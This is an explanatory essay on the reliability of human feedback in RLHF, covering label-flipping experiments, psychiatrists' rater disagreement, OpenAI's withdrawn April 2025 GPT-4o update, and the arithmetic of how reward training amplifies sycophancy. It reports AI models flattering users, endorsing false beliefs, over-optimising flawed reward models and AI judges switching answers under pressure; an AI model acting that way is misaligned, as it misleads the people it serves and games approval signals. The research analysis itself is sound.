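Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 HH-RLHF comparisons and randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unflipped labels.

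Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Halving this gap took about 16% flipped labels for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and about 33% for the larger one (2 billion). Developers more often look at accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, when the labels no longer contained information.

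The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. In the refund example, 73% of raters preferred the confident reply, which put it one point ahead. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, 64% still favour the confident reply, and the gap shrinks to 0.57 points. Accuracy is unchanged because the same reply is still ahead, but other errors in the reward model can more easily reverse a smaller gap.

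Wu tested the practical effect by using the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, then scoring the chosen answers with the undamaged model. The benefit of choosing shrank as the damage increased and disappeared at 50%, but the damaged models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, as happens in over-optimisation.

The experiment shows what a given share of wrong labels would do, but nobody knows how many real labels are wrong in this sense. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps almost destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu finds this ominous because raters are least sure about close calls. But an unsure rater would get only about half of the close calls wrong, and Wu reversed all of them.

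Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings. People discovered the bug only through manual inspection, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. In Wu's experiment, statistical tests could detect even 10% damage, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

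### AI judges as a substitute

Wu also tested 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, as judges on 200 pairs of answers each. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

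This looks much better than the human result, but the models had an easier task because their original choice was still in the conversation, while people had to rely on memory. When Wu removed the models' explanations and left only their chosen letter, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract features this jump, but only four of the 15 models got significantly worse, and six remained nearly perfect.

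The models were less able to withstand disagreement. Wu correctly stated which answer a model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91.4%. Developers have no reason to argue with an AI judge, so this matters mainly where someone's opinion appears in the material being judged. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the rates varied so much between models that a developer would need to test its own judge.

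### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Wu's raters were members of the public working on everyday questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts would do better in their own field, using three certified psychiatrists. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with symptoms ranging from mild to severe, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria.

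The researchers measured inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters judge the same items, with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

reliability = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. V(answers) is the spread that comes from real differences between answers, V(raters) is the spread that comes from some raters consistently scoring higher than others, and V(residual) is the remaining spread. A reliability of 1 would mean that the raters always gave identical scores. The reliability for all criteria combined was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflects differences between the answers. Researchers conventionally call a reliability below 0.40 poor, and all eight criteria fell below that threshold.

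| Criterion | Reliability of a single rater | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
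| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Raters disagreed most about some of the gravest subjects. Individual scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm, but the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The differences are also modest, since the gap between suicide and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, though statistically significant, is 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

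The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first, so an answer that avoided harm generally did well. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made them close the chat. Rater C emphasised cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about who is asking, so C gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries. Rater A was satisfied with an answer's boundaries if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

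Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. A gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those a 2. The rubric defines a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role, with a recommendation of professional care where warranted, and a 2 as no disclaimer, with the chatbot overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. The average of the two scores is 3, which means a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy answer, and neither psychiatrist rated these answers that way. If B also gave a 4, the average would be 3.3, which isn't a score on the scale. A reward model trained on the averages would learn to score these answers as mediocre, just as if all three psychiatrists had found them so.

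Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement would not remove it. The scores support this conclusion on boundaries, where C applied one standard almost without exception. The evidence that a complete outlook lies behind each rater's scores is weaker. They interpret C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did, but their rubric gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm. On that scale, C rated the answers as safer and less empathetic than the other two raters did. The interviews also took place after the scoring, and choice-blindness experiments show that people can give fluent reasons that had little to do with their choice.

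Reliability can also be low because the answers differ little from one another. If four capable models mostly give safe answers, V(answers) is small, and the coefficient will be low even when the raters are less than a point apart. The average harm scores, between 3.9 and 4.8, suggest that this explains some of the result.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. That figure is simple agreement, which can be high by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

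Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The users were invented and the conversations lasted one turn, so the raters had no history to consider. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response". Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent.

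### Whether a rating expresses a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of ratings, one person scored the same exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user had typed "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help.

They argue that many ratings do not express a real preference. In survey research, the idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were close to random. People who have no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because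 it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Raters with firm views can also be judging different things, if "helpful" means informative to one and comforting to another. The reward model receives a number in every case and cannot distinguish between these cases.

In PRISM, when the same person rated repeated or nearly identical items, about a fifth of the items showed a difference of at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the text was exactly the same, and attributed 57% of them to the rater having no preference. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the 57% does not apply to ratings in general. Rewording also affected ratings in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a rephrased version 0. Across requests with equivalent meanings,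 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent raters had given scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because people who score everything high have little room to vary on a scale that ends at 100, and someone who gave every request 100 would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that removing such raters improves a reward model.

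Their argument is convincing for a greeting, where people have almost no reason to prefer one reply to another, and plausible for contested questions of value. It is much weaker where one answer is plainly better, which they accept is true of many comparisons. A rater who wavers but picks the confident refund reply three times out of four has a weak but real preference, and that gives the developer useful information. If InstructGPT's rankings had been mostly noise, it would be hard to explain why a separate group of raters liked the model about as much as the people who had trained it.

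### What more raters can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to collect more and average them. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings therefore raises reliability from 0.087 to 0.22 for boundaries and from 0.295 to 0.56 for active listening. Reaching 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent, would take about 32 psychiatrists for boundaries and eight for active listening.

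But a reliable average is only one that a similar panel would reproduce. With 32 psychiatrists, the score for boundaries would depend on the proportions who think like A and like C, so recruiting a different mix would change it.

Averaging also preserves any error that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could produce such an error. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If this affected a fraction f of ratings and raised the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ in each, the overall probability would rise by f·δ, regardless of the number of raters. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split would become a 53% preference for the comforting answer.

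Training can magnify even this small shift. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 53% preference puts the comforting answer 0.12 points ahead. At an optimisation strength of β = 5, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then give the comforting one about 65% of the time.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. They have no data from raters, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, a related job. They propose checking whether raters' preferences drift as their exposure to distressing material increases, but only developers and their contractors have the records to do so.

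More elaborate statistics could correct for some individual differences, such as a rater who always scores low. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no such correction can recover a preference the rater never had.

### Better instructions and consistency checks

A clearer question would resolve some disagreements. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped their psychiatrists, and warn that long discussions can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Yet A and C disagreed about whether an answer must say outright that it comes from an AI. A rubric could award one point for that sentence, and almost anyone could check whether it was there. Whoever wrote the rubric would then have to decide whether to require it. This would not work as well for empathy, or for how firmly a chatbot should direct a suicidal user towards help.

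Consistency checks take less work than a full set of repeated ratings. A developer can show raters a few items again after some time, reword others, and reverse the order of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeats would help identify questions on which people have no settled view. They also point out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness alone doesn't explain it. Repeats cannot reveal a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from everyone else. Finding such differences takes interviews or comparisons between groups.

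A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. Research that Wu cites has found that training a model on people's approval can raise that approval without making its answers more correct.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

A developer can store opposed ratings separately, each with the outlook behind it, instead of merging them. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin. The data would then record the boundaries scores as a 4 from someone who accepts an implicit disclaimer and a 2 from someone who requires an explicit one. Jury learning, a 2022 method, similarly keeps dissenting raters' views instead of reducing them to a majority label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that preserved individual raters' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

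A developer that stores raters' disagreements could have a chatbot respond more cautiously, or send the conversation to a person, when the ratings are widely split. A crisis line could give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach matches its own. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot choose among raters so easily, because it doesn't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

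The user receives one answer, so somebody has to decide whose standard applies. Averaging the ratings is also a way of deciding, though developers rarely present it as one. Jafari and colleagues ask developers to publish the reliability of their ratings and disclose which experts' perspectives shaped a system. With that information, a patient group or a regulator could at least ask why A's standard prevailed over C's.

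## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and feedback from users

Users far outnumber paid raters and know what they wanted when they asked a question, while paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, lets users rate its answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too sycophantic.

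OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. These posts are the main source for what happened inside the company.

### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

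Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This was a quick remedy, but system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on a later model. On Monday the company started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and neither post gives the number who used the faulty version.

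### Four checks before release

OpenAI puts a candidate model through four kinds of check, including offline tests that score its answers to fixed sets of prompts. For this update, the offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

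Expert testers came closest to catching the fault. These experienced model designers talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

Safety tests could block a release, but they focused on the harm a malicious user could do with the model. They also included high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI does not give the results for this update. Even a perfect score would have been little evidence that the model wouldn't encourage someone to escalate a quarrel, because that person is not a malicious user and may never mention their health.

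The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so the test measured some of the same signals that training had increased. A model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering people would pass the test because of that flattery, and testing more users would only have made the favourable result more precise.

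OpenAI then chose to launch the update, which had good scores and happy users, despite a few testers' vague misgivings. The company now calls this "the wrong call" and says the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a remark that a model feels off is weak evidence by itself, and a developer that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But the misgivings were a good reason to delay for a few days, collect the conversations that bothered the testers, and count how often the model endorsed something it should have questioned.

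### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI could report its own actions with certainty. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had no release test for sycophancy. Its testers had raised doubts, but it launched the update because users had responded well.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative. GPT-4o's training rewarded several things, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked an answer, each with its own weight. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" is that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,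 and that thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post describes the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions.

It is unclear how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In a blog entry also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected the data for years but had apparently never used it in this way before. In its first post, however, OpenAI describes the ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models in general. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the company does not explain the difference.

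### How a reward for agreement changes a model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. They assume that training reaches its ideal solution, which weights each answer by e^(β·r). For a given prompt, it follows that

change in endorsement rate = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / E[e^(β·r)]

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and r and β are the reward and the optimisation strength, as before. The covariance Cov and the average E are taken over the starting model's answers. Endorsement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when endorsing answers tend to have larger values of e^(β·r) than correcting ones.

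Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. The starting model endorses this false belief 30% of the time. The reward model scores endorsements 1.0 and corrections 0.5, and β is 2. An endorsement has weight e^2 ≈ 7.39, and a correction has weight e^1 ≈ 2.72. The average weight is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 4.12. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) ≈ 0.98. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives an increase of about 0.24, so the endorsement rate rises from 30% to about 54%.

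Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of half a point means that raters choose the endorsement about 62% of the time, which is only a mild preference.

Undecided models are the most vulnerable because of the product 0.3 × 0.7 in the covariance. With β = 2, a model that starts out endorsing the belief 1% of the time rises to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the problem, but this holds only when optimisation is moderate. With β = 10, the same model would endorse the belief 60% of the time.

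Averages can also mislead because scores vary among answers of the same kind, and a few very high scores can dominate. If every endorsement scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3, corrections average only 0.3. If the model again starts at 30% endorsement, weak training with β = 0.5 raises endorsement to 34%, but stronger training with β = 2 lowers it to 7%, because the model learns to produce the corrections that score 3.

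The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's suspicion about its mix of rewards plausible. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point above endorsements, while the thumbs signal scores endorsements two points above corrections. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, corrections lead by 0.4 points, and training with β = 2 reduces endorsement from 30% to 16%. If it makes up 40%, endorsements lead by 0.2 points, and the same training raises endorsement from 30% to 39%. These weights are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones, but they show how a harmless signal could become damaging when given more weight.

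Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

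This is better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact percentage. The researchers had instructed the language model to be supportive in the agreeing answers and accurate in the corrections, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. These models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average weight of the endorsing answers and m₀ that of the correcting ones, the smallest penalty that stops endorsement from rising is

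λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the muscle example this is ½ · log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps endorsement at 30%. The researchers prove that this correction disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible, in the sense of KL divergence. It does nothing about the 30% that was there at the start.

The penalty is hard to apply because software has to recognise, during training, that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Users often only hint at what they believe, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a gentle endorsement. If the software mistakes a true belief for a false one, it takes half a point off a correct answer. Training also tends to reinforce answers that exploit such errors, so a penalty based on an unreliable detector can cause over-optimisation. Shapira and colleagues did not train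 a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers.

### Whether preference training is the main cause

OpenAI and Shapira and colleagues both look for the cause of sycophancy in what people reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it flattered or avoided challenging someone who wanted personal advice. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

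| Test | Model | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
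| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In personal advice, more than half of the final level of flattery was already there after pretraining, and most of the rest appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers. One of the largest later increases, OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

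These results count against the common assumption that human preferences create sycophancy, but they fit the covariance formula well enough. Under that formula, training can make a model more or less sycophantic, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured corrections on most prompts. The results also don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause, because a developer can make an already sycophantic model much worse by changing what it rewards. The three models are also small compared with commercial ones.

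Yang and colleagues conclude that blaming flattery on preferences puts the responsibility on users, even though developers choose the example answers and benefit if flattery keeps people coming back. In the GPT-4o update, likewise, users clicked on answers they liked, but OpenAI decided to turn the clicks into a reward and set its weight.

### What a click can and cannot convey

Users' ratings of their own conversations may be especially prone to this bias. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will probably prefer an answer that agrees, because it looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

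Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied what people mean by such clicks. They examined 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. They also had 24 specialists at the online marketplace eBay assess some of the products, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Participants readily used thumbs to mark an answer as helpful or unhelpful. When asked to report a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, some passed over the thumbs and searched the menus for another option. A low number of thumbs-down clicks is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers are harmless.

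Users also disagreed about whether the thumbs rated a single generated item or the whole feature, even when the page showed only one item. A developer that treats every click as a rating of one answer will therefore misread some of them. Most of the products did not explain what would happen to the feedback, including whether the company would use it to train a model for everyone. In some cases, users saw an explanation only after their vote had gone through.

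The study is small, its participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and two of its four authors are affiliated with the company. It can show that these misunderstandings occur, but not how common they are among ChatGPT users. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, since people understood them faster than the alternatives. They also recommend adding optional categories, a text box and a separate way to report serious problems.

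Even with better feedback forms, users would often rate a reply before finding out whether it was correct. The airline customer in the refund example might well have given the chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, because it was clear, polite and good news. The customer learned that it was wrong only when the airline refused the refund. OpenAI similarly says in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

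User feedback can be more useful for finding errors than for rewarding answers. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested a new model on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and checked whether the new model repeated it. Users only have to point to a possible mistake, and someone else can check whether it is one. This works for errors that users notice, but it would not catch flattery that they enjoy.

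### Which promises OpenAI kept

The clearest change is that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. This resembles the penalty Shapira and colleagues later analysed. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o model scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

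Those are large improvements, but for live traffic OpenAI gives only the relative change, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was before or after. The company also does not say whether it used the same scoring method for the training reward and the tests. If it did, the model may have learned partly to avoid whatever that method counts as flattery.

OpenAI had also promised to communicate about smaller updates, and it did so at least once, in October 2025, when it published an addendum to the GPT-5 card comparing ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October. The company had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and created new sets of test conversations. It reports that answers falling short of what it wanted dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, which in April 2025 had been a research topic outside the release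 process. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it ran long simulated conversations about emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, and the model did better than its predecessor on all three.

There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept its most important promise, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy contains scores but no threshold that would have stopped the release. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did introduce alignment tests that the model had to pass before wider use inside the company, but mainly because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act by itself. System cards do not show whether an expert tester who felt that a model was slightly off could now delay a launch, since that depends on internal decisions.

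### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Current models still take the user's side. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the models' answers with people's. People affirmed the user's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. English-language reports described this as "49% more often", but Lee points out that the figures make sense only as a difference in percentage points. The models also supported the writer 51% of the time on about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought the writer was in the wrong.

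The same study included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. A developer that relied on users' approval would have chosen the flattering version, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results. They gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. But the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In the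 paper's survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the conversations would push these people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot still supplied useful information and that people had learned to discount its flattery.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank, and participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict the Stanford result, but the Stanford experiment compared a flattering AI with one designed not to flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to be more sycophantic. People may like some agreement but dislike more. If so, approval would reward a developer for stopping at the most popular level of sycophancy, whether or not that level is good for anyone. The tasks also matter, because a choice between investments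 leaves more room for useful facts than a quarrel with a friend does.

It is uncertain whether sycophancy is growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports on a different Stanford study. It found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but that three had become worse, including sycophancy.

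Differences in measurement could explain the conflict. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a critique of one popular test, a model's score can change substantially when the user phrases a belief as a question instead of an assertion. Most studies also use an AI model to decide what counts as sycophantic, often without checking whether people would agree. Conlon and Schwardmann did check, and found that human ratings correlated strongly with the AI's. But their measure counts supportive arguments, which differ from confirming a false statement or taking someone's side in a quarrel, and a model could improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

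### What outsiders could check

Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery and save examples of it. Outsiders could also see some of the repair, and Willison wrote about the system prompt change before OpenAI published its longer account. He compares that account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. The account is unusually frank about a decision that embarrassed the company.

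People outside OpenAI had to take its explanation for the sycophancy on trust. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the reward signals, the size or results of the A/B test, the testers' comments or the offline scores. After the rollback, people could no longer test the faulty version in ChatGPT. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through OLMo 3's training because its developers had released the training data and a copy of the model from every stage. Outsiders can't do the same for GPT-4o, so they can't confirm that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal mattered more than memory or the newer data.

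OpenAI accepted responsibility, writing that users' feedback was critical to its decisions but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". But in Bovens's terms, OpenAI was an actor explaining itself without a forum. It chose what to disclose and when, and it does not have to show anyone the test results unless a court orders it to in one of the later lawsuits over GPT-4o.

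## Contract raters and what developers disclose about them

Developers also pay people to judge answers, often through contractors. Someone who rates answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, may work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, or for a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic with workers. These layers of contracting affect how much time and training raters get, and make it harder for outsiders to find that out.

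### Rating answers for Google

GlobalLogic began working on Google's AI products in 2023 with a group of "super raters", according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The group, which included writers and teachers, reviewed, edited and rewrote Gemini's replies and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. By February 2025, GlobalLogic had around 1,800 employees doing rating, labelling and training work for Google, according to a union complaint reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025).

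A developer can use ratings to train a model or only to measure how well the current version performs, and Google describes the second use. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help the company measure its systems. Poor ratings can still do harm when used only for measurement, because they may lead a company to keep the worse of two versions.

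The first full-time super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour. GlobalLogic later took on people through other firms at $18 to $22, Outlook Business reports. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, counts at least seven such firms. These firms often hire raters as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get no paid time off even when ill.

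The report draws on a survey of 160 US data workers at 28 companies, carried out between April and July 2025, and on interviews with 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Many liked the flexible hours, and some had an illness or disability that ruled out other jobs. The union and TechEquity found respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages don't describe raters in general. The interviews are more useful as evidence of how particular jobs worked.

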